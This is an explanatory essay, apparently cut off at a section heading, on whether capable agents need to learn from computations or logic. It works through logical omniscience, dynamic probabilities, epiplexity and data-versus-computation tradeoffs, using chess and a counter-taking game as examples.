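# Do capable agents need logic? Learning from computations when experience is scarce

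## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A friend explains the rules of chess to a woman who has never seen the game. On the train home, without a board or an opponent, she thinks over the rules and notices that a knight on an empty board can reach only two squares from a corner but eight from the middle. She decides to keep her knights near the middle, which makes her a slightly better player before she has played a game.

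She got no new information about the world on the train, but she learned something by working out what followed from the rules she already had. How much does this kind of learning matter to being a capable agent, human or machine? And does it require logic, or can a good account of learning from experience explain it?

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of advanced AI, asked this question in a 2019 online post titled "Do Sufficiently Advanced Agents Use Logic?". The post continued a discussion with Vanessa Kosoy, who studies agents using learning theory, the branch of mathematics that proves how well and how fast a learner can learn. Demski thinks sufficiently advanced agents will probably improve their thinking by learning from calculations they run or imagine, and that a theory of rational agency that leaves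 this out is incomplete. Kosoy thinks learning about computations may well be useful, but that its advantages need to be stated precisely, and that formal logic adds nothing workable to a simpler approach without it.

The two of them share a technical vocabulary, and some everyday words in the dispute, especially "logic" and "need", can mean several things.

### Agents and what they learn from

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, describes the usual formal picture as a loop in which the agent sends out an action and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. For a chess program, the action is a move and the observation is the opponent's reply. The reward might be 1 for a win, ½ for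 a draw and 0 for a loss, with no reward until the game ends.

A physical sample is a piece of experience that reaches the agent from the world, such as the opponent's reply to the first move. A line of play that the agent works through without playing it is a hypothetical computation, meaning a calculation about a situation the agent has not met. The calculation is also a physical event, since a brain or a chip has to carry it out, but the rules and the starting position already determine its result, while the rules don't determine what this opponent will do.

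To learn from physical samples, an agent needs some idea of what might be producing them. A hypothesis is one such idea, precise enough to assign probabilities to observations, and a prior is the set of weights the agent gives its hypotheses before seeing the evidence. Suppose a chess player meets a stranger at a club and gives a prior weight of ¾ to his being an experienced member and ¼ to his being a beginner. He brings out his queen on the second move. She thinks a beginner would do this 40% of the time and an experienced member 2% of the time. To revise her probabilities using Bayes' theorem, she multiplies each prior weight by the matching percentage, which gives 0.10 for a beginner and 0.015 for an experienced member. Since 0.10 is about 87% of the total, she should now be about 87% sure that he is a beginner.

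How she uses such knowledge depends on what kind of learner she is. In model-based learning, the agent learns to predict the world and plans with its predictions. She would learn how this man responds to various threats and choose her moves accordingly. In model-free learning, the agent learns directly which actions earn reward. She could keep a tally of which openings have beaten him and continue playing those, without modeling why they work.

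Learning theorists often judge a learner by its regret, which is how much less reward it earns than some chosen standard. Suppose a chess player has two openings to try against the same opponent, and one wins six games out of ten while the other wins five. Over 1,000 games, the better opening would win 600 on average. If she plays the worse one in 200 of those games while learning which is better, she can expect 580 wins, so her regret is 20. A regret bound guarantees that regret will stay below a stated amount across a whole class of environments. Useful bounds grow more slowly than the number of games, so the average regret per game shrinks towards zero. But regret is always relative to the chosen standard, so a bound measured against the better of two openings doesn't show how far both fall short of good chess.

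A similar guarantee holds for predictions. Her prior put ¼ on the beginner hypothesis, so whatever moves the man plays, the probability she gave the whole sequence is at least ¼ of the probability that hypothesis gave it. The base-two logarithm of her probability is therefore at most two bits below that of the hypothesis, however many moves he plays. For a hypothesis with prior weight *p*, the limit is log(1/*p*) bits. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this holds even when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. She can treat them as experts whom she trusts to different degrees, and the guarantee only compares her predictions with each expert's.

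### Logical omniscience

The guarantee assumes, however, that she can tell what each hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis that the stranger always plays the best move is easy to state and understand. But to test it against the move he has just made, she must know which move was best, and she may not be able to calculate that. Demski and Garrabrant point out more generally that someone who does not know the consequences of a belief does not know how much credit to give it when an observation comes in.

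Much of the classical theory avoids the difficulty by assuming logical omniscience, which means that an agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, an article on the formal study of knowledge and belief, describes this as a property of the standard systems in that field. The main complaint against those systems is that no human reasoner is logically omniscient. A beginner who was would know whether White can force a win from the opening position as soon as her friend had explained the rules.

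Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the assumption with Alexei, an imaginary man who plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game will do when he presses a given button.

Ordinary probability theory contains the same assumption, less visibly. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Suppose the claim is true. In standard logic, any statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies the claim about the digit. If one statement implies another, the laws of probability require the second to be at least as probable as the first. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not done the calculation and gives the claim a one in ten chance seems sensible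 but violates the laws of probability.

The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this problem much earlier. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), he observed that his own theory allowed only the probabilities 0 and 1 for a claim about the millionth digit of π, although anyone who had to bet would naturally use one in ten. One of his axioms gave logically equivalent statements the same probability, and he suggested requiring this only once the reasoner had *seen* that they were equivalent. What a reasoner may believe then depends on how much thinking she has done so far.

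Not all of the theory's founders thought it described real players, either. L. J. Savage, whose axioms are a foundation of Bayesian decision theory, illustrated his approach with the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with the proverb about crossing a bridge when you come to it. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by his son, quotes his admission that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play a game of chess by the first proverb. Savage meant the theory for what he called "small worlds", and even chess, whose rules fit in a few pages, is too big to be one.

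### What "using logic" can mean

An agent that is not logically omniscient can benefit from thinking, and people have used "logic" to refer to at least three ways of doing so.

The least demanding is learning from computations, which means improving one's ways of thinking by seeing how calculations come out. The woman on the train imagines an ending in which she has a king and a pawn against a bare king. She plays it out in her head several times, sometimes pushing the pawn ahead and sometimes leading with the king. Leading with the king tends to come out better, so she does that from then on. Her habit changed because some imagined lines ended well and others badly, without her putting a number on anything or proving anything.

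A reasoner may also hold probabilities under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts she already has. A paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, introduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), describes this as knowing a programming language and a program but not the program's output. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast it with ordinary uncertainty by imagining a computer whose algorithm we know. Our uncertainty about its output is ordinary if the input depends on a coin toss we did not see, since thinking cannot tell us how the coin landed. It is logical if we have not yet worked out what the program does, which we could do by thought alone.

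A chess player with two minutes on her clock sees a bishop sacrifice that looks as if it forces mate. She has followed the main lines but not the side ones, and she puts the chance that the mate is really there at 80%. The position and the rules determine whether it is, so examining the side lines for longer would tell her, but watching her opponent's face would not. Whether he would find the right defence, if there is one, is ordinary uncertainty about the world, and in practice she has to deal with both kinds at once. Good named chess as a case where this matters, because players save time by taking a proposition as true simply because they think it very likely.

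Formal deduction, the most demanding of the three, means deriving statements from axioms by fixed rules of proof. Demski and Garrabrant liken it to a tree that grows from a seed. In chess, for example, we can prove that a bishop never leaves the colour it starts on. If the files and ranks of the board are numbered from 1 to 8, each diagonal step changes both numbers by one, so their sum changes by two or stays the same. An even sum therefore stays even and an odd sum stays odd. Since a square's colour depends only on whether its sum is even or odd, the bishop stays on the same colour. This proof covers every bishop in every game, which no sample of imagined games could do.

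A system can do one of these activities without the others. A program that plays against itself and adjusts its preferences among moves is learning from computations, though it may have no probabilities for mathematical statements and no notion of proof. A simple theorem prover deduces but doesn't get better at deducing with practice. The distinction matters in this debate because Kosoy's doubts apply most to formal deduction, while Demski's case rests mostly on learning from computations. Showing that agents need to learn from computations, the weaker activity, doesn't show that they need formal deduction.

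### What "need" can mean

The claim that agents need logic, in any of these senses, also varies with the agents it covers.

The claim might cover every possible agent. That would make it very strong, and a single counterexample, however outlandish, would refute it. An agent that looked up its moves in a table listing a best move for every chess position would play perfectly without ever calculating a line, imagining a game or proving anything. It would be a counterexample even though somebody had to fill in the table, because the claim is about the agent and not its maker.

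It might instead cover every agent of limited size and speed. The table is then no longer an objection, since chess has far more positions than any such agent could store. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this situation with a second character, Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in and so must be smaller than it. Unlike Alexei, who can hold every possible environment in his head, Emmy cannot hold even one in full detail, so she has to use something other than exact models. To show that all agents like Emmy need a given ability, one would want a theorem that includes limits on memory and computing time.

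The claim might instead cover only the agents that training is likely to produce, where training means repeatedly adjusting a system to improve its performance. Arbital's article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* makes this type of claim about a different trait. An agent could keep paying for taxi rides that bring it back to where it began, and such an agent could be small and fast. But the agent or its programmers may notice the wasted money and stop the rides. The article argues that enough pressure of this sort should remove behaviour that is plainly worse than a visible alternative. This is a prediction about tendencies, so one agent that escapes the pressure does not refute it.

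Demski's claim about what advanced agents will do is of this last, probabilistic type. His complaint that the theory of rational agency has a gap is about agents with limited resources. Support for one does not automatically carry over to the other. A proof about all agents of limited size and speed would apply to the trained ones among them. But a behavior found in every trained network examined so far could still be an accident of how people train networks, and another agent of the same size might do as well without it.

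## What the rules of chess tell a player, and what they leave to be worked out

Thinking helps an agent only if there is something left to work out from the facts it has. In chess there is far too much to list, but in a smaller game we can count it.

Two players put 21 counters on a table and take turns removing one, two or three. Whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who has just heard these rules can tell a legal move from an illegal one and recognise a win, but does not know how many counters to take first.

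She can find out by working backwards from the end. If no counters are left on her turn, she has lost, because her opponent has just taken the last one. If one, two or three are left, she takes them all and wins. If four are left, she loses to any opponent who plays correctly, because whatever she takes leaves him one, two or three. In general, a pile is winning for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent a losing pile, and otherwise it is losing.

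| Counters left | Piles she can leave | Result for the player to move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | wins by taking 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | wins by taking 2 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 0 | wins by taking 3 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 1 | loses |
| 5 | 4, 3, 2 | wins by taking 1 |
| 6 | 5, 4, 3 | wins by taking 2 |
| 7 | 6, 5, 4 | wins by taking 3 |
| 8 | 7, 6, 5 | loses |

A pile of one needs one check, a pile of two needs two, and each of the 19 larger piles needs three, so she works through every pile up to 21 in 60 checks. The losing piles are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, so she should take one counter and leave 20.

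The pattern suggests that a player who faces a multiple of four always loses, and a short proof confirms it. If her opponent faces a multiple of four and takes *k* counters, she takes 4 − *k*. Each pair of turns then removes exactly four, so he always faces a multiple of four until she takes the last counter. With 2,100 counters, working backwards would take 6,297 checks, but anyone who knows the proof can immediately tell that the player to move loses.

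Going through every possible game would take much longer. The number of games from any pile is the sum of the numbers for the next three smaller piles, which gives 1, 2, 4, 7, 13 and so on, up to 223,317 for 21 counters. Working backwards is quicker because all those games pass through the same few piles, and she needs to settle each pile only once.

She could also learn from physical samples, by playing. Suppose she and an equally inexperienced friend choose every move at random, and she tallies how often each first move leads to a win. In the long run, taking one counter wins 49.94% of the time, taking two wins 49.96% and taking three wins 50.11%. Taking one has the lowest win rate, even though it is the only first move that forces a win, and she would need hundreds of thousands of games to notice any difference. Random games played in her imagination would mislead her in the same way,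 so the kind of calculation she does matters as well as the amount. A separate tally for each pile size would work better. With five counters left, taking one to leave four wins two-thirds of random games, while the other moves win half.

Suppose the friends change the rules so that whoever takes the last counter loses. Her tallies no longer apply, but the same backward calculation shows that the losing piles are now 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21, so she should offer to go second.

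### From 21 counters to chess

The same method would solve chess if anyone could carry it out. A theorem that goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1913 implies that either White can force a win from the opening position, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. To prove it, we label every finished position as a win, a loss or a draw and work backwards, as with the counters. The proof does not establish which of the three is true.

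The obstacle is the number of positions. The counter game has 22, including the empty table. The computer scientist John Tromp has estimated from random samples that chess has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A machine that settled a billion billion of them every second would need more than a billion times the age of the universe to finish.

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess, extended to boards of every size with more pieces on the larger ones, has no shortcut like "leave a multiple of four" that would make the number of positions irrelevant. The time needed to decide who wins from a given position must grow exponentially with the size of the board. Each enlargement of the board multiplies the work, whereas an extra counter adds only three checks to the backward calculation. They proved this by translating problems that provably have no fast solution into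 chess positions. A fast method for chess would solve those problems too, so no such method can exist. Unlike many results about computational difficulty, theirs does not rest on an unproved conjecture.

The theorem, however, concerns the hardest positions on ever larger boards. The ordinary board has a fixed size, so a complete table of best moves exists in principle, and many positions on it are easy. A player also doesn't need to play perfectly to win. The theorem rules out a quick method for perfect play on every board, but rules of thumb, such as keeping knights near the middle, can still help more often than they hurt.

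### Why standard theory puts the gap at zero

Kurt Konolige's *Belief and Incompleteness* opens with two chess programs sitting down to play. One asks the other whether it knows the rules, and it does. They agree that it must then also know whether White can force a win, and conclude that there is no reason to play.

Both programs assume logical omniscience. Chess is finite, so its rules determine the answer, but as Konolige points out, neither program could ever calculate it.

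Assuming logical omniscience is useful for predicting what a system will do. *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (Dietterich, 1986) discusses a way of describing computer systems proposed by the AI pioneer Allen Newell. We attribute goals and knowledge to a system and predict that it will do whatever it knows will achieve its goals, without asking how it works inside. For example, if a hungry monkey knows that bananas hang from the ceiling, that it can push a chair underneath them and that it can reach them from the chair, we predict that it will push the chair. This prediction assumes that an agent who knows what each step does also knows what the whole plan does. Dietterich states this form of logical omniscience as an axiom.

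This is harmless in the monkeys-and-bananas problem, but in chess it would mean knowing the outcome of every possible game, which Dietterich describes as one of the least feasible computations.

The gap is also zero in information theory. Claude Shannon's entropy measures information as the average number of bits needed to report an uncertain outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Applying a fixed calculation to the result cannot raise it, since anyone who knows the result can do the calculation too. The fact that 20 counters lose follows from the rules without any coin tosses, so its entropy is zero.

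Andrey Kolmogorov's measure of the information in a piece of data, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints it, however long the program takes to run. The measure does not involve chance. A complete table of perfect chess moves would have more than 10⁴⁴ entries, but a few pages of code that work backwards from the finished positions would eventually print it. The table therefore contains hardly more information than the rules by this measure.

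Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this fits AlphaZero poorly. AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, started from the rules and a learning method, both easy to describe, and ended with megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. They trace the mismatch to the assumption that whoever receives the information has unlimited computing power.

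### Probabilities that change with thought

Philosophers of probability had their own objections to logical omniscience. Savage, whose theory requires it, conceded in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

In the same year the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested a similar repair to Good's, in which a person has to be certain only of the logical truths she knows to be true. A person can know two facts and still not know what follows from them, because she has never put them together.

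The usual defence of the stricter requirement is that anyone who violates the laws of probability can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose that the woman with the counters, before doing any calculation, bets at even odds that the player who faces 20 can force a win. She will lose this bet in every possible world, but a bookmaker who also has not done the calculation cannot know that his profit is certain. On Hacking's view, she has made no mistake given what she has worked out, but keeping the bet after she finishes the 60 checks would be a mistake. This view permits her even odds but gives her no reason to prefer them to odds of nine to one.

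Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* applies the idea to a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory could explain. In 1915 Einstein calculated that his new theory of gravity gave the right figure, and physicists took this as strong support. But they already knew about the shift, and by Bayes' theorem a fact we are already certain of cannot change the probability of anything. They had learned that the theory implied the fact, which a logically omniscient physicist would have known without Einstein's calculation. Garber therefore lets a person assign a probability to the statement that a theory implies some fact, and raise her confidence in the theory when she finds that it does.

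I. J. Good applied the idea to chess. In the 1960s and 1970s he wrote about probabilities that change through thinking, without any new observation, which he called evolving or dynamic probabilities. The player in the earlier example thinks there is an 80% chance that a bishop sacrifice forces mate. Suppose that if it fails, it is because of a single hidden defence, equally likely to be in any of the side lines, and that she has time to examine half of them. There is a 10% chance that she will find the defence and her probability will drop to zero. Otherwise Bayes' theorem raises it to 0.80/0.90, or about 89%. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 80%, so she can't expect thinking to raise or lower her probability on average. She can still expect it to be useful, because the sacrifice would be a disaster if the defence exists. Good wanted chess programs to analyse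 further where more thought was likely to change the assessment, and to stop where the position was quiet.

The arithmetic treats the hidden defence like a coin toss whose result is hidden. This is sensible, but the ordinary laws of probability don't justify it, since they allow only a probability of 0 or 1 here. Good offered no guarantee that a reasoner who handles her probabilities this way will end up close to the truth. Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction to try to provide one.

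### New knowledge and better use of old knowledge

Dietterich approached the problem by studying programs that improved with practice. One was LEX, which solved integrals by trying the standard rules of integration in every order, so with enough time it could solve anything the rules could solve. After each problem, it marked which steps of its search had led to a solution and which had not, and generalised from these examples to advice about when to use each rule.

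By the standard of logical omniscience, practice made LEX faster but added nothing to its knowledge. Dietterich calls this symbol-level learning, in which a system computes better without adding to what it knows in principle. He contrasts it with knowledge-level learning, in which a system gains at least one fact that did not follow from its earlier knowledge. By this definition, a grandmaster's years of study count only as symbol-level learning, a conclusion Dietterich finds very unsatisfying.

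His solution is to treat the grandmaster as two systems. One contains the rules and could in principle search every line of play to the end. The other is a store of good and bad patterns on the board, which begins almost empty. The store learns a great deal, partly from lines the first system has worked through, even though the two systems together never learn anything the rules did not already imply.

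The store can learn by generalising from examples or by deduction. Suppose the woman with the counters works out the piles up to eight, notices that four and eight lose, and concludes that every multiple of four loses. She has generalised from two examples, and in a different game she might have been wrong. LEX learned in this fallible way. Its successor, LEX2, deduced the exact conditions under which a step would help, which is closer to her proof that she can always answer *k* with 4 − *k*. Both methods use calculation to improve her play, but only the second requires formal deduction.

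In a later review, *Machine Learning*, Dietterich calls it an unfortunate consequence of his definition that a program which knows the rules of chess also knows the optimal strategy. He describes an alternative, due to Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, that counts only explicit beliefs. A program might explicitly believe whatever it has stored or can compute within a fixed time. A player allowed ten checks explicitly knows about piles up to four from the rules alone, since those take nine checks and a pile of five would take twelve. Once she memorizes "multiples of four lose", she knows about piles of every size. This matches ordinary speech much better, but it means that anything that makes a program run faster, such as a better compiler, counts as learning.

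### Information for an observer with limited time

Explicit belief separates what an agent can work out in time from what it can't, but it doesn't measure how much there was to learn. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for this called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity".

To define it, we fix a time limit *T* and consider all programs that can, within the limit, assign a probability to any possible dataset and also generate datasets with those probabilities. Each program *P* gets a score in bits:

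length of *P* + average of log(1/*P*(*X*)),

where *X* is the data and *P*(*X*) is the probability the program gives it. The second term is the number of bits needed to record the data with the help of the program's predictions, so good predictions make it small. The program with the lowest total is the best description available within the time limit. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this much time can extract, while time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

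A million coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any other program could. A million alternating zeros and ones have little of either. The counter game also has little epiplexity, since dividing by four is a short and fast way to tell whether a pile loses. A list of chess positions with their correct results would probably have more. The few pages of code that work backwards would reproduce the list if there were no time limit, but under a time limit a good program has to be long, because it has to store patterns that it has no time to recalculate.

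Finzi and colleagues prove that calculation can create information in this sense, though their proof covers only random information. It assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, as most cryptographers believe. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell apart from coin tosses. If it stretches 256 bits into a million, Shannon's entropy is still 256 bits, because the seed determines the whole string. For an observer with limited time, however, the entropy rises to nearly a million bits. The epiplexity hardly rises, so the calculation gives the observer almost nothing to learn.

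Finzi and colleagues studied structure in experiments with cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each on or off, that change together in steps. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. They started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Three rules of similar size gave very different results.

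- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state. Apart from what happens at the edges, 48 steps just move the row along by 48 places. The models learned this quickly, and the data had little entropy and little epiplexity.
- Under rule 30, each cell takes its left neighbour's state, or the opposite state if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on. The models made no progress, so the data had maximal entropy and no measurable epiplexity.
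- Under rule 54, a cell flips if at least one of its neighbours is on. The models kept improving slowly as they received more computing power. The data had a moderate entropy and a high epiplexity.

The result for rule 30 depends on the learner. A short program that applied the rule 48 times would predict every row perfectly, with about 3,000 cell updates for each, but the models did not find it. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks, because nobody can search through all programs, and their simpler estimate relies on a heuristic argument that they say is not rigorous. Their figures therefore measure what this kind of network extracts from the data with a given amount of computing.

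Another experiment used real chess games. Some models trained on the moves followed by the final position, and others on the final position followed by the moves. Predicting the position from the moves only requires applying the rules, while predicting the moves from the position is harder because it requires inferring how the game could have gone. The total Shannon information is the same in either order, but the data had more entropy and more epiplexity when the position came first. With little computing power the difference disappeared, presumably because the models learned only surface statistics.

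Epiplexity gives a workable answer to how a player can learn from rules she already knows. It doesn't show that what she learns will help her win, because it counts all the structure in the data, whether or not a given task needs it. The theoretical guarantee is also much weaker than the experimental results. The general theorem guarantees only that some data exist whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size, which is very slow.

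### Data in place of computing time

If an agent with limited time can learn from its own conclusions, examples that state those conclusions should save it work, and learning theorists have proved that they sometimes do. In 1989 Anselm Blumer and colleagues, who had just shown how many examples a learner needs when computation is unlimited, suggested that there might be a trade-off between examples and computation. Later researchers found such trade-offs, at first in problems built from cryptographic codes, which were of little interest in themselves.

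*More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) describes a more natural problem in which a fast method needs more examples than a learner with unlimited computation. An example would be predicting whether people will click on an advertisement from the words they searched for, where there are *n* possible words and each search uses at most three. The learner gives each word a weight and tries to make the sum of the weights in a search give the right prediction as often as possible, though even the best weights may sometimes be wrong. For a given accuracy, a number of examples proportional to *n* contains enough information. But if a widely held conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic puzzles is true, no fast method can learn from so few. The paper gives a fast method that uses about *n*² examples. With about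 *n*³, a learner can simply keep a table of every possible search and predict whatever happened most often. If *n* is 1,000, the paper's fast method needs roughly a thousand times as many examples as a learner with unlimited computation.

The mechanism is easier to see in a more artificial example from *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025). Each puzzle in the example has *n* yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions that they must satisfy together. Somebody picks a secret puzzle and answers questions. Each question consists of a puzzle and a number, *i*. If the puzzle is the secret one, the answer is the *i*th digit of an encoded solution, and otherwise it is 0. The learner sees some questions with their answers and has to predict the answers to the rest.

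A single example with the answer 1 reveals which puzzle is the secret one. A learner with unlimited time can then solve it by trying every combination, and so predict all the answers. A learner with limited time can wait for more examples, which gradually reveal the solution. The solution is encoded redundantly, so most of the digits are enough to recover it. These later examples would be worthless to a logically omniscient learner, but they save a real one an enormous amount of work. Blanc and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to *n* allows fast learning, while any learner with fewer than a certain fraction of *n* examples needs exponential time. This result assumes the standard conjecture that the puzzles take exponential time to solve. Assuming only that P differs from NP, they still prove a gap between fast and slow learning, but a less sharp one.

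The rules of chess are like the statement of the puzzle, and good play is like its solution. A beginner who buys a book of annotated games is also using data in place of computing time, since everything the annotator says about the best moves already follows from the rules.

The same results also show that an agent with little experience can sometimes make up for it by computing, though this may take a very large amount of computation. With 100 variables, a learner that does without roughly a hundred examples may have to try 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Computing also can't replace experience entirely. The learner still needs at least one useful example to find out which puzzle it is facing, just as a chess player can't work out by analysis alone whether a new opponent is a beginner.

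Real learners can sometimes use less data and less computing at the same time. *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) describes cases where a network trained repeatedly on a small set of examples reaches a given error in fewer steps than one that sees a fresh example each time. This is compatible with the theorems, which compare the best possible learners for each budget. Daniely and colleagues observe that extra data can never hurt a learner that is free to ignore it, but an actual training method may not use its data so well.

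The theorems also concern a single task. The learner that tries all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations solves one puzzle and is no faster at the next. A chess player who works through an imaginary ending hopes to play other endings better too, but a trade-off between examples and computing time does not show that she will.

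## Demski's argument that capable agents learn from computations

Demski's 2019 argument rests on the idea that success at one task can show an agent which ways of thinking will work at a very different task. This is a bolder hope than carrying lessons from one chess ending to another, but he thinks it is already true of prediction and should be true of calculation as well.

1. An agent ultimately wants reward (task A), but reward often gives it little feedback.
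2. Predicting observations (task B) is a different task with far more feedback, and ways of thinking that predict well tend to be good at earning reward.
3. A capable agent therefore learns from how its predictions turn out, and a theory of rational agency that leaves this out is missing something.
4. Reasoning about computations (task C) differs from both earning reward and predicting. It too offers plenty of feedback, and ways of thinking that do well at it tend to do well at the other two tasks.
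5. So a capable agent will probably learn from computations as well, and a theory of rational agency that leaves this out is missing something.

Demski supports the step from prediction to calculation with an analogy and some examples, and says that he isn't offering a precise conjecture.

### Why an agent that wants reward should predict

Kosoy had told Demski that an agent can judge its hypotheses by how well they predict, so it has no need to consider logic. Demski responded by questioning the need for prediction, asking why an agent that wants reward shouldn't judge its strategies by reward alone.

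One reason is that predictions give an agent more feedback than results do. If a chess player plays 20 games of 40 moves each against a man at her club, she gets 20 results but 800 replies to predict. She can also watch him play other members, which gives her no results of her own but hundreds more replies to predict. If an agent acts effectively in a kind of situation it has only watched before, Demski takes this as a sign that it learned from watching.

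Good predictions help only if they concern something that matters. She could become very good at predicting when the man will sip his coffee and still not win another game. Demski accepts that prediction uses computing time. He thinks an agent should predict while it is still looking for an effective strategy, and that it has little need to predict once it has found one.

### A better prior over strategies

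Demski then raises a difficulty for his own view. A model-free learner judges strategies only by the reward they earn, but one of those strategies might be to predict an opponent's reply from past replies and choose the move that does best against it. Outwardly, this is a rule for turning past observations into a move, like any other strategy. A learner that tries it and wins will keep it, and will then be making predictions although nobody designed it to. Demski concedes that building prediction in from the start may therefore give the learner only "a better prior over strategies", meaning that it begins with more weight on strategies that predict.

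That could still be a large benefit. Suppose a learner has 1,000 strategies, needs ten games to test each, and only one is good. If it tests them in random order, it will play about 5,000 games on average to find the good one. If the good strategy is one of ten that make predictions, a learner that tests those ten first needs at most 100 games.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* that a model-free learner can need exponentially more episodes than a model-based one. They constructed a family of environments in which each episode consists of *H* decisions. A model-based learner that knows the family finds a nearly optimal strategy after a number of episodes that grows only as a power of *H*. A model-free learner needs a number that grows like 2^*H*, which is about a trillion for 40 decisions. If it gets far fewer, then in at least one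 environment in the family it has at least a one in three chance of ending up with a strategy that earns less than half of the greatest possible reward.

The result depends on what counts as model-free. Sun and colleagues define a model-free learner as one that has access to an observation only through how its candidate strategies, or its candidate estimates of future reward, respond to it. They show that a richer set of candidates can reveal the missing information and remove the gap. The theorem might therefore not apply to a learner whose strategies build their own models, so part of Demski's difficulty remains. The model-based learner also needs the stronger assumption that the true model of the environment is among its candidates.

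The same difficulty applies to calculation, because a strategy can run calculations inside itself just as it can make predictions. Demski accepts that here, too, the benefit may be only a better prior. But an agent can get a better prior in different ways. The woman on the train started her first game with more weight on strategies that keep knights near the middle, a preference she had reached by thinking. A designer could have given a program the same preference, or the program could have learned it from thousands of games. Demski claims that capable agents will often improve their priors by thinking, as she did.

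### Puzzles that an agent sets itself

Demski imagines an agent that makes up mathematical puzzles to strengthen its reasoning. The woman with the counters could do this by using a rule of thumb to guess the result for a pile of 11, then checking her guess by working backwards. She would learn something about her rule from each puzzle without needing an opponent.

Demski rejects limiting such an agent to calculations that it knows will finish, even though the limit would ensure that every puzzle has an answer it can check. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. Any advance test that admits only calculations that finish must therefore exclude some that would have finished, and those might be the ones worth learning from. In the eighteenth century, for example, Leonhard Euler conjectured that four fifth powers never add up to another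 fifth power. A program that searches for an exception finishes only if Euler was wrong, so an agent with this restriction would have had no reason to allow it. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin ran such a search and found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. The restriction would make no difference in chess, because every line of play ends eventually and the practical limit is time.

Demski would also let the agent practise on questions that are not well defined, because it makes sense to test rules of thumb on scenarios closer to real life. The feedback on these questions is worse because no rules determine the answer, as when the woman imagines how her friend would take losing at chess. If she has a mistaken idea of her friend's character, it would produce both her guess and the imagined reaction she checks it against, so the two would agree and she would learn nothing.

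An agent could also improve its reasoning without test cases by proving that a method works, as the woman with the counters did. But a rule like "keep knights near the middle" has exceptions, so the agent can't prove that it always works. The obvious way to learn how often it helps is to look at cases.

### Getting things right on the first try

An agent that has worked through many imagined games has had, in Demski's words, "lots of tries" before its first real one, so he expects it to have a reasonable chance of getting some things right on the first try. In the counter game, for example, a player who makes the 60 checks takes one counter and wins her first game.

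No agent can do this in every environment. If a prize is behind one of two doors and nothing indicates which, then whichever door an agent's method selects, the prize is behind the other one in some possible environment, and further thought doesn't help. An agent may also have such a poor prior that it is still learning when the important case arrives. For example, a chess player who strongly suspects that her friend invented the rules as a joke will not prepare well for her first game.

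For these reasons Demski says that he means "on the first try" informally, to point at something about generalisation, or how well an agent copes with situations it has not experienced. For chess, he says more specifically that once an agent understands the rules, its play should be limited by thinking time and not by the number of games it has played. Kosoy later sketched a more exact condition along these lines.

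Demski also reasons backward from quick success to its cause. If he saw an agent quickly pick up a game that requires as much reasoning as chess, he would suspect it of learning from hypothetical simulations at some level. The suspicion is reasonable, but the agent might instead have played a similar game, such as shogi, or read thousands of annotated chess games, for which other people had done much of the calculating.

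The agent might also be using search, working out each move from scratch. The player who makes the 60 checks wins her first game this way. If she then forgets the results, she has used hypothetical computations without improving how she thinks, and she will need another 60 checks for the next game. Quick competence is therefore better evidence that an agent calculates than that it learns from its calculations.

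Some of these explanations are easy to tell apart. If the rules change, a player can still calculate good moves but can't rely on memorised ones. To distinguish search from learning, we can let a player think for as long as she likes before the first game, then give her two seconds per move in later games. She will still play perfectly if she has learned to leave a multiple of four, but she won't have enough time if she depends on search.

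### Judging an agent over a sequence of problems

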